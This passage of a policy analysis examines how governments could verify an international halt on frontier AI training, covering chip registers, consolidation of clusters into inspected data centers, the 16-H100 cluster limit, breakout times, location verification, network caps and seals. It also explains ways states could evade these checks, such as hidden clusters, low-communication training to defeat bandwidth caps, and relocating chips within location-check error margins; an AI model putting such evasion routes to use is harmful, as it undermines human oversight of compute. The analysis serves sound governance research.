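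Scher and colleagues don't count on electricity monitoring to find clusters smaller than 10,000 H100e, which looks too pessimistic for a government searching its own territory. Parshall's evidence suggests that it would be one of the better ways to find small clusters, if the law allows it. About 85% of American commercial meters record use at least hourly, so many utilities already have the data. Privacy is the main obstacle. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued over the searches in Sacramento, although American law protects businesses' records less strongly than those of households.

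### Proving to a rival that the register is complete

A government searching its own territory can compel companies to answer, send in the police and read the electricity meters. A rival government has none of these powers there and has to consider that the other government may be lying. Parshall's method assumes that inspectors can trust the meter readings, so it gives a rival little assurance about a country whose government controls the utilities. Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyze mutual verification between rival governments.

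Scher and colleagues rate the tools differently when one state is checking another. They rule out sting operations, because running them on foreign soil would violate the other country's sovereignty. Interviews become less useful, since foreign inspectors could probably conduct only a limited number. Whistleblowers become very useful for detecting secret projects of every size, because even a carefully divided project employs many people. The draft agreement would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum.

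Sales records are also very useful for finding chip holdings of every size. Scher and colleagues argue that even a classified government program probably bought its chips through traceable channels. China could check American declarations against production records from outside the United States, because the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all advanced processors. But American inspectors would have no such foreign record for chips that Huawei makes and sells within China.

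If one state suspected another of hiding chips, it could request a challenge inspection under the draft. The host country would have to give inspectors access within 24 hours, and each country would receive at most 20 such inspections a year. If 131 undeclared clusters were spread among 235,000 sites, 20 random visits would have about a 1% chance of finding one, so challenge inspections would be useful only for following up on good intelligence.

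Challenge inspections also have a serious weakness where they matter most, in the United States and China. The draft requires its Executive Council to approve each inspection by consensus, and those two countries would be the council's first members, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the clause is modeled, an inspection instead goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council votes to stop it.

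Nuclear inspectors keep similar accounts for each facility. They add what arrives to the opening stock, subtract what leaves, and compare the result with what they measure there. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a chip register as an analogous system that tracks chips from manufacture to destruction. Chips are easier to account for in one way, because each can have its own serial number, while measurements at a plant that processes uranium or plutonium always have some error. But missing chips are harder to find. Scher and Thiergart note that chips have few distinctive physical features and are hard to tell apart from other computers at a distance. Accounting also covers only the facilities that a country has declared. Scher and colleagues point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency relied on intelligence from member states when it investigated undeclared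 nuclear work in Iran and North Korea.

A state could probably never prove that it had declared all its chips. If its records matched the manufacturers', random checks found nothing, and its rivals' intelligence agencies found no sign of a secret site, that would be fairly strong evidence against a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips but only weak evidence against one with 100. Scher and colleagues want states to start gathering intelligence on each other's clusters before an agreement takes effect, so that they have an independent estimate to compare with the declarations.

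### Registration duties in late 2026

No proposal for a general register of AI chips had become American law by late 2026. The closest measure was the Chip Security Act, an anti-smuggling bill that the Senate was considering in mid-November for its annual defense bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The version Rehman quotes passed a House committee in March. It lists on-site audits or inventories as one of several ways to check that a chip has not been diverted, and gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose a requirement. It covers only chips exported or already abroad, so it would leave out most of the world's stock, which is in the United States.

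## Moving chips into monitored data centers

A government with a complete register would know where its chips were, but not what they were computing. Scher and colleagues argue that inspectors need continuing physical access to check this, because an owner could probably bypass any remote check on today's chips. Article V of their draft agreement therefore requires every cluster above 16 H100e to be in a declared facility that inspectors can enter. They think this is the only feasible option for now, short of destroying the chips.

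### What would move and what would stay

Data centers with more than 10,000 H100e would stay where they are if their operators could add enough security and monitoring equipment. Clusters below 1,000 H100e would move into a smaller number of secure facilities. The draft sets no default for clusters between those sizes, so governments would presumably decide case by case.

The main reason to move small clusters is that inspectors can't cover every site. Scher and colleagues cite the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant. If 1% of today's stock, about 480,000 H100e, were in clusters averaging 100 H100e, the same rule would require 9,600 inspectors for 4,800 clusters. If those chips were in ten buildings, it would require 20. The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours from an airport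 with scheduled international flights. The agreement's technical body could order a country that still had too many sites to consolidate further.

Owners would keep legal title to their chips and use them over a network for permitted work, such as running existing models. Governments could offer cheap electricity to encourage owners to cooperate, or buy the chips outright. Scher and colleagues do not think this arrangement would be too burdensome, because cloud customers already use chips in other people's buildings. That is reasonable for most owners, but some businesses bought their own chips to keep sensitive data on their premises. In the United States, owners might also demand compensation under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use.

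Smaller sets of chips could stay outside the declared facilities as long as nobody gathered them into a larger cluster, used them for prohibited training or rotated them among sites to avoid monitoring. The draft also forbids breaking up a cluster to get below the limit, so the owner of 24 H100s could not keep them out of a declared facility by putting 12 of them in another building.

### The definition of a covered chip cluster

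A covered chip cluster is any set of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. Chips count as a single cluster if they are in the same place, if the machines holding them can exchange more than 25 gigabits of data per second, or if they work together over a network at any speed. Two standard servers with eight H100s each are at the limit and so exempt, but three in the same building are covered. A single server with eight of Nvidia's newer B200s is also covered.

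Scher and colleagues chose the number 16 mainly because 16 H100s would need two years to reach the prohibited level of 10^24 FLOP. They consider such a long run "somewhat impractical" and expect training on this scale to pose little risk as long as the agreement also restricts research on better algorithms.

The draft measures cluster size in H100e, which it defines by the chip's 16-bit rate, but the two-year figure assumes 8-bit training, which is twice as fast. Using the faster rate is cautious because an evader would probably train in 8-bit, and the draft counts an 8-bit operation as a full FLOP.

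Cost is another reason for the limit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would affect very few individuals, and nobody would exceed it by accident with a few old game consoles. A lower limit would also be harder to enforce, because smaller clusters are harder to find. Scher and colleagues expect even a limit of 16 to be challenging to enforce. Their MIRI paper *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* goes further and says that a cluster of 16 H100s "probably isn't reliably monitorable."

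MIRI added a second limit in April 2026, after its modeling showed that someone could train a large model, at extra cost, on many scattered clusters below the old limit. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) gives the new definition, which also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s.

The new wording leaves some doubt about whether the memory limit covers consumer hardware. MIRI describes the limit as applying to high-bandwidth memory, which is found in data center chips but not in gaming cards. However, the definition refers to "accelerator memory", which could include the memory in gaming cards too. On that broader reading, 54 RTX 4090s would exceed the limit, compared with about 96 under the computing limit alone. Three Apple desktops with 512 gigabytes of memory each might also exceed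 it, and a hobbyist could plausibly own those. Negotiators could remove the ambiguity by naming the types of memory that count.

### Space and power at the receiving sites

The data centers that receive the chips need enough power to run them. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that the world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts, or about 0.7 kilowatts per H100e. At that rate, moving 1% of today's stock would take about 340 megawatts at the receiving sites. The largest AI data center in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the New Carlisle site that Amazon runs for Anthropic, can draw about three times that much, or 1,037 megawatts. Moving 5% would take about 1.7 gigawatts. The real figures could be higher, because small clusters probably contain more old chips than large ones,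 and old chips need more power for the same computing rate.

Power on this scale is hard to get quickly. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* notes that getting electricity and a grid connection can take years in parts of the United States, even though the country is among the fastest in the world. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites Epoch AI data showing that the shortest construction time for a frontier data center so far is about four months, and the shortest planned for a gigawatt-scale site is 12 months.

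The draft's 120-day deadline for moving every covered cluster is about as long as that record construction time. The treaty text published with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* acknowledges that governments might have to build more data center capacity, which could delay the move. Scher and colleagues want states to prepare the receiving sites before the agreement takes effect. The halt would probably also free some capacity, since companies would no longer need all the chips they now use for training. Operators could switch some of these off and use the power for the incoming chips.

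Finding data centers that can house the equipment is a smaller problem. According to Compute Law Blog's *Colocation agreements and SLAs for AI data centers*, AI equipment typically needs 10 to 30 kilowatts or more per rack, and the most advanced servers need up to 132 kilowatts. A server with eight H100s draws roughly 8 kilowatts, so most AI data centers could take a few. A liquid-cooled rack of 72 Blackwell chips could go only to a site built for such racks.

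If no suitable site had room, a government could still meet the deadline by putting the chips in a guarded warehouse. The draft already provides for chips to stay switched off, under continuing checks, when inspectors cannot verify their use. Storage would satisfy the inspectors, but the owners could not use their chips until space became available.

### Transport and downtime

Transporting the chips looks manageable. About 13 standard servers hold 100 H100s, and they would fit in one truck. If 1% of the stock were in 4,800 clusters of this size, moving it would take 4,800 trips. The required 14 days' notice would leave 106 days for the moves, or about 45 trips a day worldwide. Inspectors would accompany all major moves.

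A truckload of 100 H100s was worth about $3 million when new, and thieves or a dishonest government could divert it on the way. Inspectors would therefore need to check serial numbers at both ends and record who held the chips in between. After delivery, they would have to make sure the chips stayed there. Scher and Thiergart suggest that both sides monitor the entrances used to move equipment in and out of a data center. They rate this as highly feasible, because existing fences and cameras would probably be enough if both sides could use them.

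The cost to an owner depends mostly on whether the receiving site is ready. If each chip depreciates by $5,000 a year, a cluster of 100 would lose about $19,000 in value during two weeks out of use, and $500,000 during a year in a warehouse. Long delays would also be expensive for the economy. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that opening a 100-megawatt American data center a year late costs more than $500 million over its lifetime. At that rate, a one-year delay for 340 megawatts would cost about $1.7 billion, though the value of computing power could change a lot under a halt.

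### Whether 16 is too strict

Critics of the limit can point out that much larger training runs have already happened without causing a catastrophe. With 16 H100s, matching the training run for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B would take 76 years, longer than most people expect a halt to last. With a limit of 64, it would still take an evader 19 years, and many universities and small companies would not have to move their chips.

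MIRI replies that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need. Better algorithms and data keep making models more capable at the same amount of compute, and the agreement would take effect a year or two after the drafters chose its limits. MIRI also suspects that current models are already close to some dangerous capabilities, such as autonomous AI research. It would keep new models below today's frontier as a precaution, even though it does not think today's models are dangerous in the relevant sense.

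This disagreement is mainly about the limit on training compute, since the cluster limit mostly follows from it. If a hidden cluster should need two years to complete a prohibited run, prohibiting runs of 10^24 FLOP gives a cluster limit of 16 H100e. A threshold of 10^25 gives 160, and 10^27 gives 16,000. At 10^27, a government could leave nearly all small clusters where they are and concentrate on sites big enough for satellites to find. Anyone who accepts 10^24 therefore has good reason to accept a cluster limit near 16 H100e. Critics who think 10^24 is needlessly low should dispute that number before the cluster limit.

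### Whether the limit would have to fall

A two-year test is also fairly lenient for a halt that might last decades. Sixteen H100s that ran for ten years without failures would perform about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times the prohibited amount. Keeping a ten-year run below 10^24 FLOP would require a limit of about three H100s.

Progress in algorithms would lower the limit further. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, the equivalent of today's 16 H100e limit would be about five H100e after one year and less than two after two years. MIRI adds that recent data suggest a much faster decline.

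Scher and colleagues mention eight H100e as a possible lower limit. In a footnote to *Article II* of the treaty on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, the drafters acknowledge that a limit of 16 is twice what the book called clearly safe, but they think it is likely still safe for some time. The head of the technical body could lower the limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it.

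Lowering the threshold is much easier than enforcing it. Each reduction would make more owners subject to the rule, and governments would need far longer than 30 days to find and move their clusters. MIRI already doubts that anyone can reliably monitor clusters that small. If the draft's research restrictions failed to slow algorithmic progress, moving ever smaller clusters could keep up with it for perhaps a year or two.

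### Military and intelligence sites

Armed forces and intelligence agencies are likely to refuse foreign inspectors, and some of their data centers would exceed the limit even if they did no AI work. The draft allows more automated monitoring and less physical access at sensitive sites. Scher and colleagues say this would make the agreement easier to accept, but admit that other members might consider it unfair.

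Exempting even a very small share of chips would defeat the agreement's limit. The United States has about 72% of the world's AI computing power, or roughly 35 million H100e. If it withheld 1% of this for military use, those 350,000 H100e could in theory perform 10^24 FLOP in under an hour. A workable compromise therefore has to change how inspectors check military sites without exempting those sites from checks altogether.

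Choussat and Khoja (2026) argue in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* that inspection of sensitive sites is realistic because the United States and Russia let each other's inspectors into military bases to count nuclear warheads. They propose putting inspectors inside AI companies and data centers to examine the hardware and read internal records. The precedent is encouraging, but checking computers is harder than counting warheads, which inspectors can do without learning any secrets stored inside them. A useful check on an intelligence agency's chips might reveal what the agency was analyzing.

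Governments could reduce this conflict by keeping military AI chips in separate buildings from the computers used for other secret work. The draft already asks states to avoid mixing AI chips with unrelated hardware. For buildings that states open to inspection, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests checking the design for hidden rooms that could hold extra chips, a practice borrowed from nuclear inspection. Neither measure would help with undeclared military sites, which foreign governments would have to find like any other hidden cluster.

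### Breakout from a declared site

Moving chips into known buildings does not stop the host government from expelling the inspectors and using them. Under the settings used throughout, 100,000 H100s perform about 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP a day:

100,000 × 1.979 × 10^15 × 0.5 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 8.5 × 10^24

They would reach 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the draft's limit, in about 12 days. The largest site in the world was this size in September 2024, but Epoch AI finds that the record has doubled every seven months since. The bottom row of the table shows Meta's Prometheus as of June 2026.

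| Size of site | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 1.2 days | 117 days | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 H100e | 2.8 hours | 12 days | 117 days |
| 760,000 H100e | 22 minutes | 1.5 days | 15 days |

These times are optimistic for the host. At 20% utilization, the 12 days become 29. The host would also need a training program, data and staff. If inspectors had replaced the fast connections between chips with slow ones, technicians would have to rewire the site. But a government planning to break out could prepare most of this in advance.

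Scher and colleagues answer that chips in known places are easier to watch and, if necessary, disable. A government that expected others to disable its data center would have less reason to resume training there. Most of the danger would exist without consolidation anyway, because the largest sites would stay where they are and the small clusters that moved would add relatively little computing power. Consolidation would also give other governments a clear warning, since they would know the same day if their inspectors lost access to a declared site, whereas a training run at a hidden site might finish before anyone noticed.

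This answer is convincing only if other governments can act within days. Choussat and Khoja suggest that a state shut out of its rival's data centers could respond with export controls, sabotage of chip suppliers or cyberattacks on training runs. The first two would mainly affect future chips and do little to stop a 12-day run. A cyberattack could work in time if the attacker had already prepared it. Otherwise, the state could only cut off the site's power or attack the building, which no government would do lightly to a nuclear-armed rival.

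### Leaving the agreement lawfully

The draft also requires a state that leaves openly to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, either transfer all its covered clusters to sites approved by the Executive Council or make them permanently inoperable. Transferring 35 million H100e from the United States would require about 24 gigawatts of capacity abroad, more than 20 times that of New Carlisle, so in practice the United States would have to destroy most of its AI chips.

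Finke recommends a notice period of only four months, so that members could leave in time to stay ahead if a country outside the agreement suddenly acquired enough chips to catch up. That country would need about four months to build a data center. Finke also argues that an agreement that restricts sovereignty too much makes violations more likely. Such violations are a serious problem for the draft's clause, since a government that wanted to keep its chips would have no reason to give notice. North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a discouraging precedent. The United Nations does not recognize the withdrawal as legitimate, but sanctions did not stop the country's weapons program.

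### Ways to lengthen the breakout time

A longer breakout time would make the agreement less dependent on a fast response. *AI breakout time*, an essay from September 2026, proposes a target of at least two to three years, modeled on the former Iran nuclear deal, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. The estimate of breakout time could easily be wrong, so the target includes a margin to ensure governments have at least one year to react.

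The essay counts the time needed for research as well as computation. If computation were the only delay, keeping a country two years away from 10^26 FLOP would mean limiting it to about 1,600 H100e in total. No arrangement that leaves millions of chips in working data centers can meet that limit. The essay therefore also considers deleting the most capable existing models, so that anyone who broke the halt would have to start from less capable ones.

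Limiting each data center to 10,000 H100e would help somewhat, because a single site would then need 117 days to reach 10^26 FLOP. But today's stock would fill about 4,800 such sites, nearly seven times the roughly 700 nuclear facilities that international inspectors monitor, and a government that broke the halt could link several sites together.

Scher and colleagues mention two stronger measures that the draft does not require. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters. This would allow a fast response to a breakout, but each country would have to trust the other not to use the switch in an unrelated dispute. The two countries could also put important data centers in third countries, which could seize or destroy the chips if the owner's government left the agreement. That would be more practical for a few of the most dangerous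 clusters than for the whole stock, and the host country would also need monitoring because the chips would be on its soil.

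## Adding monitoring to chips already in use

The monitoring that governments could add to existing AI chips today would catch careless owners and some smugglers, but probably not a state determined to cheat. Monitoring that rival governments could rely on would take several years to develop and install. Even that would not expose hidden chips, because an owner can decline a software update, and someone has to find a chip before attaching a device to it.

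A retrofit adds monitoring or limits to a chip or server that has already been sold. If retrofits were reliable enough, owners might not have to move small clusters into declared facilities, and governments would need fewer inspectors. The table lists the options from lightest to heaviest, and its last column gives a rough judgment of the most capable opponent each could handle.

| Retrofit | What it shows or limits | What the chip needs | Who must cooperate | Enough against |
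|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location software | The chip's identity and rough location | A built-in secret key and a network connection | Manufacturer and owner | A careless owner or unskilled smuggler |
| Devices on network and power lines | Data moving between servers, electricity used | Nothing | Data center operator | A company that admits inspectors |
| Seals, enclosures and cameras | Whether anyone has opened or moved the hardware | Nothing | Operator and host government | A criminal, or a state that allows frequent visits |
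| Recall and refitting | What the chip computes, and possibly what it may compute | A board or server with room for a new processor | Manufacturer, owner and rival governments | Possibly a state, after years of development |

### Which chips can prove their identity

Anyone who checks a chip remotely has to know that the reply comes from that chip. The usual solution is attestation, in which the manufacturer stores a secret key inside the chip, the chip signs its replies with that key, and the checker verifies the signature with a matching public key. The chip should also accept only firmware (its built-in control software) that the manufacturer has signed, because otherwise an owner could change what the chip reports.

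Nvidia developed these features mainly for cloud customers, who wanted proof that the company renting them a chip could not read their data. The H100 has them. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that, according to Nvidia's documentation, the processor already contains the key needed for location checks, and that these checks have been demonstrated successfully on H100s.

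Nvidia's own software supports fewer chips than this suggests. In December 2025, the company planned to offer location checks first on its Blackwell chips, which have more attestation features than the older Hopper (H100) and Ampere (A100) generations, and was examining options for those, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025). Almost a year later, it still supported attestation only on Blackwell and the next generation, Vera Rubin, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

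That leaves out a lot of hardware, including the 4 million Hopper chips that Nvidia had shipped outside China by October 2025.

Accelerators from before the A100 mostly lack the security features because few customers asked for them then. Gaming cards mostly lack them because gamers own their cards and don't need protection from a cloud company. Google, Amazon and Huawei would each have to write updates for their own chips, so the United States would be relying on a Chinese company's software for Huawei's chips.

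Someone with physical access to a chip might also be able to extract a stored key. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying GPUs by small physical differences between chips instead. Their method recognized GPUs with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests. In principle, it might also work for older chips that have no key, but small tests are weak evidence that it could tell millions of chips apart. Someone would also have to record each chip's fingerprint in advance, which again requires finding the chip.

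### How location checks by signal delay work

GPS is a poor way to locate a chip because its signals are too weak to get through data center walls and are easy to fake. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, published in 2024, found methods based on signal delay the most promising. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply and returns it. No signal can travel faster than light, so the time this takes sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

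maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives the chip's reply 4 milliseconds after sending a request, the chip is at most 600 kilometers away. Mainland China is more than 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, so the chip cannot be there. Using several landmark servers can narrow the area further.

Signals in optical fiber travel at only about two-thirds of the speed of light, cables rarely run straight, and network equipment adds delays, so a chip looks farther away than it is. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University puts the accuracy of location estimates at about 20 miles at best, Voltgrid News reports. Twenty miles of fiber adds only a third of a millisecond to the round trip, so greater accuracy would require knowing the network's delays very precisely.

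An accuracy of 20 miles is enough for most export controls, which mainly depend on which country a chip is in, but it is much less useful for enforcing a halt. A circle with a 20-mile radius covers about 1,250 square miles, enough for a large city and many of its suburbs. An owner could move chips from a declared data center to a secret one across town without changing the result. The check also can't show who is using a chip or what it is computing.

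The checks themselves would be cheap. According to IAPS research cited by Transformer, the firmware update might cost less than $1 million, and the system would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 each per year. The servers would therefore cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. By one IAPS estimate, deployment could take as little as six months. James Petrie, a former Intel firmware engineer, expects the update to be fairly little work, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*.

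Investigating chips that stop replying would cost far more. A landmark server cannot distinguish a broken chip from an unplugged or stolen one. If 10 million chips were replying and 3% or 4% failed each year, roughly a thousand a day would stop replying just because they broke, and someone would have to visit or otherwise account for each one. Data centers that stay off the internet for security would need on-site audits from the start.

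### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia introduced its location software, Fleet Intelligence, in 2025. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the software for neoclouds (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. The software lets these companies prove the identity and location of their chips to US export officials.

Customers install the software themselves, so it can be added to chips already sold. It covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs so far, around 1% of the about 10 million AI chips that Epoch AI's estimates imply Nvidia had sold by late 2025. According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia has not announced when the new requirement starts, which chips it covers, or what happens to a company that refuses.

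Nvidia's servers receive data from the chips through Fleet Intelligence but cannot send commands back, and the company says its GPUs have no "kill switch", as Free Malaysia Today reported. An enforcer could use the software to learn that a chip had moved, but not to stop it from working.

Nvidia relies mainly on commercial pressure to get customers to accept the software. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes a report that cloud providers must join a monitoring program to qualify as official partners. This is a strong incentive only for companies that want Nvidia's next generation of chips. Under a halt on chip production, Nvidia would have no new AI chips to withhold, so governments would have to require the software by law.

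### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress was close to passing such a law for exported chips in early December 2026. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported on December 4 that House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defense bill. Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott had just given the last approval they needed. Congress had not yet voted on the combined bill.

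Earlier versions show how the act would work. The original bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), would have required location verification on advanced chips before export, starting within 180 days of becoming law. Representative Bill Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), proposed in June, would allow a year instead and accept audits or a reliable company's statements in place of signal checks.

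Under the June text, a chip must have a security mechanism when someone exports it, re-exports it, or transfers it within a foreign country. A chip that has been in a Malaysian data center since 2024 would need nothing new until its owner moved or transferred it. However, the Commerce Department could verify the owner and location of chips already exported, and keep a record of where each one is and who uses it. For a halt, that record could be more useful than the location checks, because it would give a census of chips abroad a starting point.

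The text exempts chips inside the United States and chips that manufacturers neither design nor market for AI data centers, such as gaming cards. It also gives the Commerce Department no mandate to require kill switches or to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware. Stronger mechanisms could follow, but the timetable allows two years for the first assessment of them and up to two more years before they are required.

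The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. According to Newsroom America, Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could implement the requirements. Nvidia did not confirm this, but the H100 demonstration and the spread of Fleet Intelligence make it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible on newer chips. They don't show whether the checks could withstand a hostile government, but the act does not depend on that.

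### Devices on the network and power lines

Monitoring equipment outside the chip works with any generation of chip, so inspectors could use it on A100s, Huawei accelerators or gaming cards. The data center's operator has to let them install it and come back to check it.

A device on the cables between servers could count the data passing through or limit its rate. The adjustments that chips exchange during training contain far more data than the text a chatbot sends and receives, so inspectors could slow training by capping the rate while leaving enough capacity for some permitted uses.

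Capping each server's connection at 1 gigabit per second would make a training run of 10^24 FLOP take at least 20 years. The run would produce a 90-billion-parameter model, so each exchange of adjustments between servers would be about 180 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter and would take at least 24 minutes. With 4 million tokens per step, the run would need about 450,000 exchanges.

But a method such as DiLoCo, which exchanges adjustments up to 500 times less often, would cut this to about 15 days. A much tighter cap would interfere with running large models across several servers, so inspectors would probably also need a way to check what the data were for.

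Newer hardware would be harder to monitor. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips is enough for a prohibited run, and a device outside the rack would not detect the data passing over its fast internal connections. Inspectors would have to install their equipment inside the rack, which is harder to do without disrupting the owner's work.

Power meters are simpler but provide less information. With the settings used earlier and about 1 kilowatt per H100 for the whole server, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes roughly 280 megawatt-hours. A cluster of H100s that had used only 10 megawatt-hours could not have completed the run. But 100 H100s busy with permitted work would use 280 megawatt-hours in about four months. The total would then not show whether the chips had done the run or permitted work, and inspectors would have to look for differences in how power use varied over time. Meters are therefore best for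 confirming that chips are switched off.

Harack, Trager and colleagues favor a more ambitious version of this approach in *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led study from July 2025. They would install dedicated verification hardware in ordinary data centers. Governments would also create a separate data center that both sides had verified, where they could run checks on sensitive data without revealing it to each other. A military agency might accept this more readily than foreign inspectors reading its files.

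Harack and colleagues deliberately assumed difficult conditions, in which developers could train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, algorithms would improve quickly, and agreements would have to cover secret military and intelligence work. Even so, they concluded that governments could verify rules on data center computation after five years of serious effort, though they do not think governments could do it today. This is encouraging for known data centers, but the monitoring hardware works only where someone has installed it.

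### Seals, enclosures and cameras

Nuclear inspectors use seals and cameras to learn whether anyone has touched equipment between visits. The same tools would work on AI hardware of any age. A seal could cover a single server, a rack or the door of a room, and a camera could show whether anyone had carried chips in or out.

A seal reveals tampering but does not prevent it, so inspectors have to return before an owner could finish a prohibited run. Monthly visits would be enough for a cluster of 100 H100s. A cluster of 1,000 would need weekly visits, and one of 10,000 would need live cameras or inspectors permanently on site.

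The more chips an enclosure holds, the more often it has to be opened for repairs. If 9% of the chips in a sealed room of 1,000 failed each year, technicians would have to open it about every four days to replace them promptly. If each eight-chip server were sealed separately, each would be opened less than once a year on average, but inspectors would have 125 seals to check instead of one. Chips in storage are much easier to seal because they need no repairs, cooling or network connection.

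Seals and cameras could be enough against a criminal or a dishonest company, because police can investigate a broken seal. They are enough against a state only if inspectors supply and control the equipment and the state keeps letting them in. If the state stops letting them in, other governments will at least know that something has changed.

### Recalling chips for refitting

The most extensive retrofit would involve returning chips to a workshop, where technicians would add a tamper-resistant processor and seal it and the accelerator in one casing. Aarne and Petrie propose this processor in their plan for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" (FlexHEG), which relies mostly on building it into new devices.

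Refitting an old accelerator is harder than building the processor in from the start. The chip and its memory sit together in one package, so technicians could add a new processor only to the surrounding board or server. Someone who removed the accelerator from its casing could still use it as an ordinary chip, so the casing would have to prevent removal or make the chip unusable when someone forced it open.

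Rival governments would also have to trust the design. Aarne and Petrie argue that existing commercial security features are unlikely to be good enough, because manufacturers designed them for lower stakes and were in a hurry to release the chips. One alternative is to use two security processors, one from each bloc, and lock the device if their outputs differ. Neither side could then exploit a secret flaw in its own processor without the other's processor exposing it. Aarne and Petrie think the extra cost would be acceptable, perhaps raising the overhead from 5% to 10%.

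Refitting the roughly 20 million chips that existed in late 2025 would be a large industrial project. Finishing in two years would mean processing about 27,000 chips a day. If all the chips were in eight-chip servers and each server took a technician one day, the project would need about 5,000 technicians. Governments could do this, but they would also have to manufacture the new parts and have inspectors watch the work.

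A recall would make it illegal to operate any chip without the new processor after the deadline. Police who found a cluster of such chips could show that the processors were missing instead of proving what the cluster had been training, which is much harder. But the recall itself would reach only owners who complied and chips whose locations the authorities knew.

### How long stronger versions would take

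In a 2024 report, Aarne, Fist and Withers give the standard estimate of development time: two to five years for ideal mechanisms, with less secure but possibly workable ones available within months. The estimate is for monitoring a state that could break the mechanisms but would face serious consequences if others caught it.

MIRI, which drafted the treaty on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, wrote in 2025 that it knew of no significant progress since that report, so it counted the two to five years from then. Equipping the world's chips would come after that. MIRI cites an estimate of about four years for this step if new chips had to be manufactured, but is optimistic that governments could retrofit existing chips in one to two years if they were already tracking them.

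Together, the two stages would take three to seven years from the start of serious work. The figure for retrofitting is a guess, and it seems ambitious because it would mean recalling 27,000 chips a day. The estimate would be more realistic if most chips stayed in their data centers and technicians added monitoring equipment around them.

Most progress since 2025 has been on lighter forms of monitoring. Nvidia's location software is in use, and Tee and Happel have shown that identifying a GPU without a stored key may be possible. Neither would let one government verify what another's chips are computing. The Chip Security Act would increase demand for location checks but do little to speed up development of the stronger mechanisms that a halt needs.

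Retrofits would still be worthwhile even if they took seven years. If 3% or 4% of chips failed each year, at least three-quarters of today's chips would still be working by then. In the meantime, governments would have to rely on inspectors at declared sites, or keep the chips switched off.

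## Switching off, buying back or destroying chips

Governments that don't trust monitoring can switch off or destroy existing chips. They could switch chips back on within hours, but replacing destroyed chips could take more than a decade if they had also closed the factories. Buying the world's whole stock would cost roughly $0.8 to $1.4 trillion at current prices. Buying only the small clusters, which are the hardest to monitor, might cost between $8 billion and $72 billion, depending mostly on how many there are.

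### Four ways to take chips out of use

| Option | Time to reverse | How inspectors would check | Cost to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power down under seal | Hours or days | Power meters, thermal cameras, seals | Lost use |
| Disconnect and store | Weeks | Serial numbers, sealed containers | Lost use, moving and reinstalling |
| Sell to the state | Depends on what the state does with them | Sales records and serial numbers | Little, if the price is fair |
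| Destroy | Months to more than a decade | Tests beforehand, witnesses, certificates | The chip's whole value |

Barnett describes powering down chips as a last resort for states that don't trust each other's monitoring. The states would switch off or physically disconnect their chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm it. A shutdown is much easier to check than what a running chip is computing, because an unplugged server draws no electricity and gives off no heat. Koopmanschap and Barten also rely on complete shutdown if all other monitoring leaves doubt, since the operator of a consolidated site can cut the power to every chip from a single point.

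But the operator can restore the power from the same point. A site with 100,000 H100s could pass 10^24 FLOP about three hours later, so the seals would need alarms that alert foreign inspectors immediately.

Removing the chips and storing them elsewhere would further delay their return to use. Cloud companies now take weeks to install new servers, and reinstalling old ones would probably take about as long. Scher and Thiergart discuss an enclosure that destroys the chip inside when someone breaks the enclosure open, which would make stored chips useless to a government that seized them. They expect the enclosure to take one to five years to develop.

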